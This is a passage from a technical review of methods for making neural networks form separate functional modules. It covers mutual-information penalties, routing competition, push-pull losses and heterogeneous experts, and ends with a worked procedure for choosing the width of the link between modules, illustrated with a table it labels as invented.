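A high M shows that important weights serve mostly one rule, but not that each rule has an independent module. Shi and colleagues therefore kept only the weights selected for one rule and set the others to zero. The remaining network still did well on that rule and worse on the rest. They reported the size of this gap for one set of networks, trained with a much higher learning rate and extra emphasis on one rule. Relative to the full network, accuracy on the selected rule exceeded average accuracy on the others by 0.16 to 0.19 when the emphasized rule was ab or a(a + b), and by much less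 when it was a² or b². Guessing gets about half of the binary digits right, so the gap could not reach 1, but these values still suggest a good deal of overlap.

The best evidence that the parts have usable functions comes from recombining them. Shi and colleagues fed the output of the addition part, together with a, into the multiplication part to compute a(a + b). Without retraining, this chain matched or beat the full network on that rule at the two strongest penalties. However, the parts are sets of weights that can share units, so there is no boundary between them where one could count a link's connections.

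### Penalizing shared information

A designer who already knows where the boundary is can penalize what crosses it. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, divided a recurrent layer into two halves and left all the connections between them in place. Their loss was

loss = task error + λ₁ × half the sum of the squared weights + λ₂ × Î

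where Î is an estimate of the mutual information between the halves' activity. Calculating this quantity directly is impractical for many units at once, so a second network, T, estimates it. T takes a pattern of activity from each half and returns a score. Some pairs of patterns come from the same moment, and others come from moments shuffled at random. The estimate is

Î = average of T over the true pairs − log(average of e^T over the shuffled pairs)

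If the halves are independent, true pairs look just like shuffled ones, and no scoring rule can raise the estimate above zero. If the halves share information, T can learn to score true pairs higher than shuffled ones. Training alternates between 20 updates to T to raise the estimate and one update to the main network to lower its loss.

In one task, a network of 40 units had to remember two bits, which brief pulses switched on or off. Tomoda and colleagues measured how far each half's activity followed a different output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This score averaged 0.62 with the information penalty and 0.07 without it. The wiring changed much less, with Q averaging 0.11 out of a possible 0.5 and staying below 0.1 in half of the 20 runs.

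They describe those ten runs as having separate functions without separate wiring, but in the example they show, one half did both jobs while the other produced little except noise, so the functions were not separate either. A half that does nothing satisfies the penalty perfectly because it shares no information with the other.

The second task was to separate the sum of two chaotic signals into its parts. With the penalty, about 59% of the output weight from each half went to that half's preferred output, compared with 51% without it (output separation scores of 0.173 and 0.021). The activity separated more than this small difference in wiring suggests. An algorithm that grouped units by correlated activity recovered the two halves almost perfectly in the penalized networks (0.93, where 1 is exact agreement) and hardly at all in the others (0.02).

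Removing the penalty on squared weights confirmed that a network's activity can show a division that its wiring diagram doesn't reveal. Output separation fell to 0.041 and Q fell from 0.088 to 0.013, while the activity score fell only from 0.49 to 0.46.

When a task requires communication, the information penalty also applies to information that the modules need to share. In the parity-choice task, if each module represents its own digit and the other's parity, the two share 2 bits. The penalty applies to both bits, even though at least one is necessary when the modules' readouts compete. It also penalizes correlations in the data. If half of all pairs match by design and the rest are independent, two unlinked modules that represent only their own digits share 0.90 bits. That figure can fall only if a module represents its own digit less well. Penalizing only the information shared beyond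 what the task requires would avoid this, but the designer would first have to know how much the task requires.

### Competition for inputs

A silent module is a risk in any method that rewards modules only for being different. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* deals with it directly. Rossigneux and Haroun let blocks of units in one layer of their image classifier compete for each image. The block with the strongest total activity stays on, and the method sets the rest to zero. A softmax also turns the blocks' activities into shares, and the loss includes

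routing loss = average entropy of the shares for one image − entropy of the average shares

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. With four blocks, it ranges from 0, when one block has everything, to 1.39, when all four have equal shares. If each image is routed entirely to one block and the four blocks receive equal numbers of images, the routing loss is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39. If one block receives every image, the loss is 0 − 0 = 0. If every image is split equally among all four blocks, it is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. The loss is therefore lowest when each block handles a different quarter of the images. It doesn't use the class labels, which affect training only through the ordinary classification error.

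The test of class information showed that this competition divided the work, while forcing the weights into clusters hardly did. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, also went to the same block about three times as often as expected by chance.

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same routing loss in which all the blocks stayed on. The blocks still came to prefer different classes, but each classified poorly on its own because training had made them dependent on one another. Measuring activity would suggest that such modules are specialized, but they would fail the criterion of separate modifiability.

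Accuracy also depends on which layer is divided. In single training runs, dividing the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while dividing either of the next two did not lower it. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with a sparsity penalty, where early layers stayed shared and later ones specialized. Early features such as edges are useful for most classes, so it makes sense to divide a network after the layers that detect them.

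This kind of competition suits tasks where one module can handle an input alone. It couldn't solve the parity-choice task as it stands, because that task requires both modules to work on every example.

### A separating loss compared with isolation

If a loss can separate functions in a fully connected network, removing the connections may be unnecessary. Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026), in *The Neural Division of Labor*, compared the options in August 2026. Their image classifiers had shared early layers followed by two hidden layers, in which each class had its own group of units, or expert. A "push-pull" loss rewarded activity in the correct expert:

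loss for one image = log(total activity) − log(activity in the correct expert)

If the correct expert has 80% of the activity, the loss is 0.22, and if it has 10%, the loss is 2.30. The researchers trained three networks. The first had all possible connections between experts and used the usual classification loss. The second had the same connections but used the push-pull loss. The third also used the push-pull loss, but the researchers removed every connection between its experts. They then converted all three to spiking networks. The results for handwritten digits were as follows.

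| Network | Accuracy | Spikes per unit per step | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, usual loss | 98.18% | 0.247 | 2,560,000 |
| Connected, push-pull loss | 98.15% | 0.044 | 492,000 |
| Isolated, push-pull loss | 98.15% | 0.041 | 37,000 |

Bazhenov and colleagues conclude that the loss and the isolation each contribute. The table shows that the loss accounts for nearly all of the fall in activity. On two harder sets of images, the isolated experts were slightly more active than the connected ones. Isolation cut the number of operations by a further factor of 9 to 13, mostly because there were fewer connections. With ten experts, removing the connections between them leaves a tenth of the connections between the hidden layers, so each spike triggers about a tenth as many operations.

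The connected network developed strong negative weights between experts, so each one suppressed the others. Some activity still leaked into the wrong experts, and the network used some of its weights to cancel signals that never arise when the experts are isolated. However, its experts could still communicate. The comparison lacks a network with isolated experts and the usual loss, which would show how much isolation achieves by itself.

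The researchers also tested whether the experts could learn new digits without forgetting old ones. They trained the networks on some of the ten digits, then on the rest, with only blurred average images as reminders of the earlier ones. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped to 20–30%, while the isolated network stayed at 80–90%. The connected network with the push-pull loss stayed accurate when it had first learned up to six digits, but did worse when it had first learned more.

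Much of the protection came from freezing weights rather than from isolation itself. Before the second round of training, Bazhenov and colleagues froze the weights of the old experts in both networks that had them. When they left the isolated experts' weights free in one test, accuracy on the old digits fell to about 40%. Separate experts did make it possible to know which weights to freeze. In a harder test that added one digit at a time, the isolated network still had an advantage, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because the text gives the network's final accuracy as 54% and a figure caption gives it as about 40%.

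### Experts of unequal size

Modules may also fail to form stable roles because nothing makes one preferable to another. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (Cook, Akarca and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a difference in size would be enough to give them stable roles. Each of the network's three layers had an expert with 32 units, an expert with 16, and a connection that skipped the layer. A small router set how much each option contributed at every time step. The network learned 82 cognitive tasks of varying difficulty.

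Unequal expert sizes alone did not produce stable pathways. To measure consistency, Cook and colleagues multiplied each expert's contribution by the square of its size, which gave every task a score for how much computation it used. The correlation between these scores across 20 training runs was only 0.03. Adding the score to the loss as a penalty raised the correlation to 0.15. Dividing the penalty by the current error on each task raised it to 0.71, because the penalty for using large experts was small while the network was still learning a difficult task and grew once it had succeeded.

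The pathways also depended on experts that seemed unimportant. When the researchers blocked every expert that contributed less than 2.5% to its layer's output, accuracy fell from 98% to about 16%. They fixed this by randomly switching off low-contribution experts during training, with a probability of up to 80%. After that, blocking experts that contributed up to 25% reduced accuracy by only about 10 percentage points.

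Whether the experts' functions separated is harder to judge. Without the largest experts, the final network could still do easy tasks but struggled with difficult ones, so the experts had divided the tasks by difficulty, which is different from each expert doing its own sub-task. The consistency score also tracks the quantity that the loss penalizes, so part of its rise shows only that the penalty worked, not which computation each expert performs.

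### What the methods require and how far one can rely on them

Penalties on connections require the least knowledge in advance. A designer who doesn't know how a task divides can apply an L1 penalty and look for structure afterwards, although separate outputs for each sub-task clearly help. Objectives that reward separation require the designer to specify at least the number of modules, and the push-pull loss also requires a class for each module, but the designer then knows where the modules are.

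The reported costs in accuracy are mostly small.

| Method | What the designer specifies | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty with swaps | positions for the units | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Information penalty, memory task | two groups of units | 20 of 20 runs succeeded | 20 of 20 runs succeeded |
| Competition for images | number of modules | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| Push-pull loss, connected experts | a class for each expert | 82.8% | 83.3% |
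| Push-pull loss, isolated experts | a class for each expert | 82.8% | 82.7% |
| Switching off experts at random | sizes of the experts | 98.2% | about 86% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they show how much each method hurt performance in its own setting but can't be used to rank the methods. The distance penalty also did more harm than its row suggests. It raised the error by about a quarter on the pair of independent formulas, but roughly eightfold on formulas that shared features and elevenfold on one that required combining intermediate results, though from very low starting values. For the sparsity penalty, the only comparison of this kind is between a joint network and separate networks for each rule. In a short side experiment, the separate networks were right 87% of the time and the joint network 76%, but both were trained with the penalty, and the separate networks used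 five times as many weights in total.

The methods differ more in reliability than in accuracy. With competition for images, the winning block carried 0.94 bits about the class, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so even a poor run was far above the alternatives. With the information penalty, the activity score on the memory task varied widely (0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.32), so a designer using this penalty would have to train several networks, probe each one and discard those with an idle half. For the push-pull loss on up to 100 image classes, Bazhenov and colleagues plotted only the best of ten runs, so the plot doesn't show how often a run goes wrong.

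These small losses in performance may also depend heavily on the tasks. Remembering two independent bits requires no communication between the halves, and neither does recognizing one class at a time after shared early layers. Separation should do little harm in such cases, since one could remove the link altogether, as the isolated experts show. On the parity-choice task, a penalty would have to remove the surplus information but keep the one necessary bit, so choosing its strength would be as hard as choosing a width.

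## Choosing a width that serves both the task and the separation

A narrow link is only useful if the network can still do its task. To choose a width, a designer needs to know how too little communication hurts task performance and how too much affects separation. Some of the evidence comes from reservoir networks, whose recurrent connections are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the readout, so the wiring stays as the experimenter set it.

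### When too little communication hurts

Rodriguez, Izquierdo and Ahn (2019), in *Optimal modularity and memory capacity of neural reservoirs*, varied the share of connections that ran between groups of units while keeping the total number constant. In one experiment, a network of 50 groups of 10 units received a random stream of zeros and ones, and the readout had to reproduce the input from one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. Memory was worst when nearly all connections stayed inside the groups. It was best when about 20% ran between them, and declined beyond that. For recalling whole sequences after a delay, the peak was near 10%.

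This optimum depends on the type of unit. The units in these networks turn their total input z into the activity

1 / (1 + e^(−10(z − 1)))

so they stay nearly silent until several signals arrive together. One signal of 0.5 produces an activity of 0.007, but three produce 0.993. Connections inside a group help its units activate one another, and connections between groups spread the activity, so the network needs both. A tanh unit responds to a single signal of 0.5 with an activity of 0.46 and doesn't need this reinforcement. According to the study's 2017 preprint, the optimum does not exist for tanh or linear units. Dividing those networks into groups simply reduced their memory.

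The reservoir results give no reason to expect an intermediate optimum in Béna and Goodman's modules, because those modules use tanh units. The results do suggest that a narrow link can reduce a network's memory. The decline at the wide end doesn't carry over either, because Rodriguez and colleagues removed a connection inside a group for every one they added between groups, whereas a designer who widens a link usually leaves the modules intact. The groups also had no functions of their own, so the experiment couldn't test separation.

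*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (Dehghani, June 2026) probably does not support an intermediate optimum, because the networks it selected seem to be no more modular than chance. Dehghani used a genetic algorithm to select reservoirs that predicted a chaotic system well, and found that their modularity stayed in a narrow band around 0.44. But this figure is on a scale where 0 is the lowest modularity in the population and 1 is the highest. The original values of Q ran only from −0.028 to 0.036, so a Q of exactly zero, the level expected by chance, becomes 0.028 / 0.064 = 0.44.

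The reservoirs were already in this band in the first generation, and modularity barely correlated with prediction error (0.08). The algorithm also chose only general settings, such as the number of units and connections, and then wired each reservoir at random. The study is therefore very weak evidence that selection favours any particular degree of modularity.

The most relevant evidence on performance comes from networks that learn to act. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how performance changed in three environments as the share of connections between modules was varied. The best share was always in the lower part of the range, but the exact value depended on the environment and the training settings. The proposed explanation is that some connections between modules help when actions depend on one another and hurt when they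 don't. The experiment did not measure whether each module kept its own function.

With more than two modules, it also matters which ones the connections join. In *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs*, Milisav, Luppi and colleagues (2026) compared tanh networks with eight modules of 50 units. Some had evenly spread connections between modules, while others had more connections between modules in the same half of the network. At the same density and modularity, the second kind had better memory and did better when each half had a different task. These networks had fewer connections between the halves, which probably reduced interference. A designer with several modules should therefore choose a width for each pair instead of one width for all.

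### What happens when the link is cut

A network may rely on the link between its modules without needing it. Rinaldo, Friedman and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on both points in *Left/Right brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics*. Their network moves a simulated arm with six muscles. Its two halves represent the hemispheres of the brain, and each has two layers of five units. The link, which has no trainable weights, condenses each layer's activity into two numbers and adds them to the matching layer on the other side. One half was trained with a loss that favours efficient movement, and the other with a loss that favours a stable position.

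After training, Rinaldo and colleagues cut the link, froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer for one pass through the data. The network recovered almost all its performance at reaching for a target but remained much worse at holding the hand still against random forces. They infer that the half trained for stability had been using signals from the other half.

Networks trained without a link from the start held the position for about 3 fewer of the 50 time steps than linked networks did, but they reached targets faster and slightly more often. Part of the drop in performance after cutting the link may therefore reflect how the network adapted to having it. However, when both halves were trained with the same loss, linked networks reached targets faster than unlinked ones.

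The link also allowed damage to spread. Cutting off one half's input did more harm than removing that half's contribution to the output. The researchers attribute this to faulty signals that the half without input keeps sending to the healthy half. This is a failure of separate modifiability, and a designer who wants damage to stay local should test for it.

Rinaldo and colleagues tested only one link width, so their results can't show how wide a link the arm needs. They do show that measuring how much the link helps requires training a network without one, because cutting the link in a trained network only measures how much that network relies on it.

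### A procedure for two modules of 25 units

Suppose a designer is building a network for the parity-choice task, with separate inputs, competing readouts and all 100 pairs of digits equally common. The task needs at most 1 bit in each direction. Sending both bits limits the separation score to 0.889, and the accuracy target has to exceed the 80% that unlinked modules could reach.

The designer should set targets for both accuracy and separation before seeing any results, such as 90% accuracy and a separation score of at least 0.75. With perfect recognition of a module's own digit, a probe could then identify the other digit up to 32.5% of the time, compared with 20% from parity alone.

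The next step is to train networks with 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 100 and 625 connections in each direction. The widths are closest together at the narrow end because Béna and Goodman found the sharpest change in separation there. Ten random starts per width make 80 networks, which is feasible at this size. The learning rate and the scale of the initial weights should be the same throughout, and each network should train until its accuracy levels off. Otherwise a narrow link might look inadequate only because it learns slowly. The connections should also be free to move during training, as they are under Deep-R.

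For each network, the designer records the accuracy, the four probe accuracies and how often each module gives the answer.

Wider links also add weights (1,250 for a full link), which might raise accuracy even without useful communication. Adding one unit to a module adds 846 parameters: 784 input weights, 51 recurrent weights, 10 readout weights and a bias. Two unlinked modules of 26 units therefore have more parameters than two fully linked modules of 25. If the unlinked 26-unit modules do no better than unlinked 25-unit modules, the extra parameters probably don't explain a wide link's gain in accuracy.

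The following table uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice. They are averages over ten networks at each width, except in the last column.

| Connections in each direction | Accuracy on the task | Probe accuracy, own digit | Probe accuracy, other digit | Separation | Networks meeting both targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 96% | 10% | 0.96 | 0 |
| 1 | 76% | 96% | 12% | 0.93 | 0 |
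| 2 | 81% | 96% | 16% | 0.89 | 0 |
| 5 | 87% | 96% | 21% | 0.83 | 2 |
| 10 | 92% | 96% | 25% | 0.79 | 8 |
| 25 | 94% | 96% | 39% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 68% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 625 | 95% | 94% | 86% | 0.09 | 0 |

The rule is to take the narrowest tested link that meets the accuracy target and then check its separation. Here that link has 10 connections, and its separation score of 0.79 passes. The designer could then try 6 to 9 connections, since 5 fell short of the accuracy target and 10 met it.

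The last column matters because a designer uses individual networks, and an average can hide the ones that fail. Two of the ten networks with 10 connections failed, so the designer would have to test each new network before using it. Even if all ten had passed, the true failure rate could be as high as one in four, because at that rate all ten would still pass about 6% of the time. The chosen width also needs to be checked with new random starts and new test images, since the best result in a sweep is partly luck.

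If the designer had required a separation score of 0.85, no width in the table would have worked. The link with 10 connections falls short of that score, wider links separate the functions even less, and narrower links miss the accuracy target. The designer would then have to relax a target or change something other than the width, for example by replacing the continuous link with a code that carries exactly 1 bit. The low accuracy of Béna and Goodman's narrowest links suggests that a real sweep could easily end this way.

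The next width up is still worth testing before rejecting every width, because separation sometimes improves with width, as it did at first in the bouncing-ball experiment.

Finally, the designer can cut the link in the chosen network and briefly retrain its two readouts, keeping them separate because a shared readout could learn to solve the task without the link. Accuracy should then fall to 80% or below. If it stays higher, information about the other digit must be reaching a module or its readout by another route, such as an input that the modules share by mistake.

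### How to recognize a failure

A poor result can have several causes, and making the link narrower helps with only some of them.

| Failure | Sign | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Link too narrow | Each module recognizes its own digit, but accuracy is no better than without a link | Give each module the other digit's true parity as an extra input and retrain. Accuracy should rise. |
| Link leaking | A probe names the other digit much more than 20% of the time | Train a probe on the messages for odd digits only, then for even digits only. Accuracy above 20% means they carry more than parity. |
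| One module deciding everything | One module gives far more than half of the answers | Disable the other module's readout. Accuracy should hardly change. |
| Separation fading during a run | The separation score is lower at the last step than earlier in the run | Block the link after an early step and probe again at the end. Separation should now last. |
| Task that cannot be divided | Accuracy improves only as the answering module learns the other input | Check whether the correct answer and that module's own input together reveal the other input, as they do in addition modulo 10. |

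The test for a narrow link also helps distinguish that problem from poor training. If accuracy stays low even when the modules receive the true parity, the problem is in the modules or their readouts, and widening the link may only hide it by letting one module compute more of the task.

When one module dominates, the modules may be too large for the task. Rinaldo and colleagues found that in larger versions of their two-sided networks, one half often dominated, and with regularization the other half's weights went to zero. They suspect that the larger networks had more capacity than such simple tasks required. Repeating the sweep with smaller modules and the same numbers of connections would test this.
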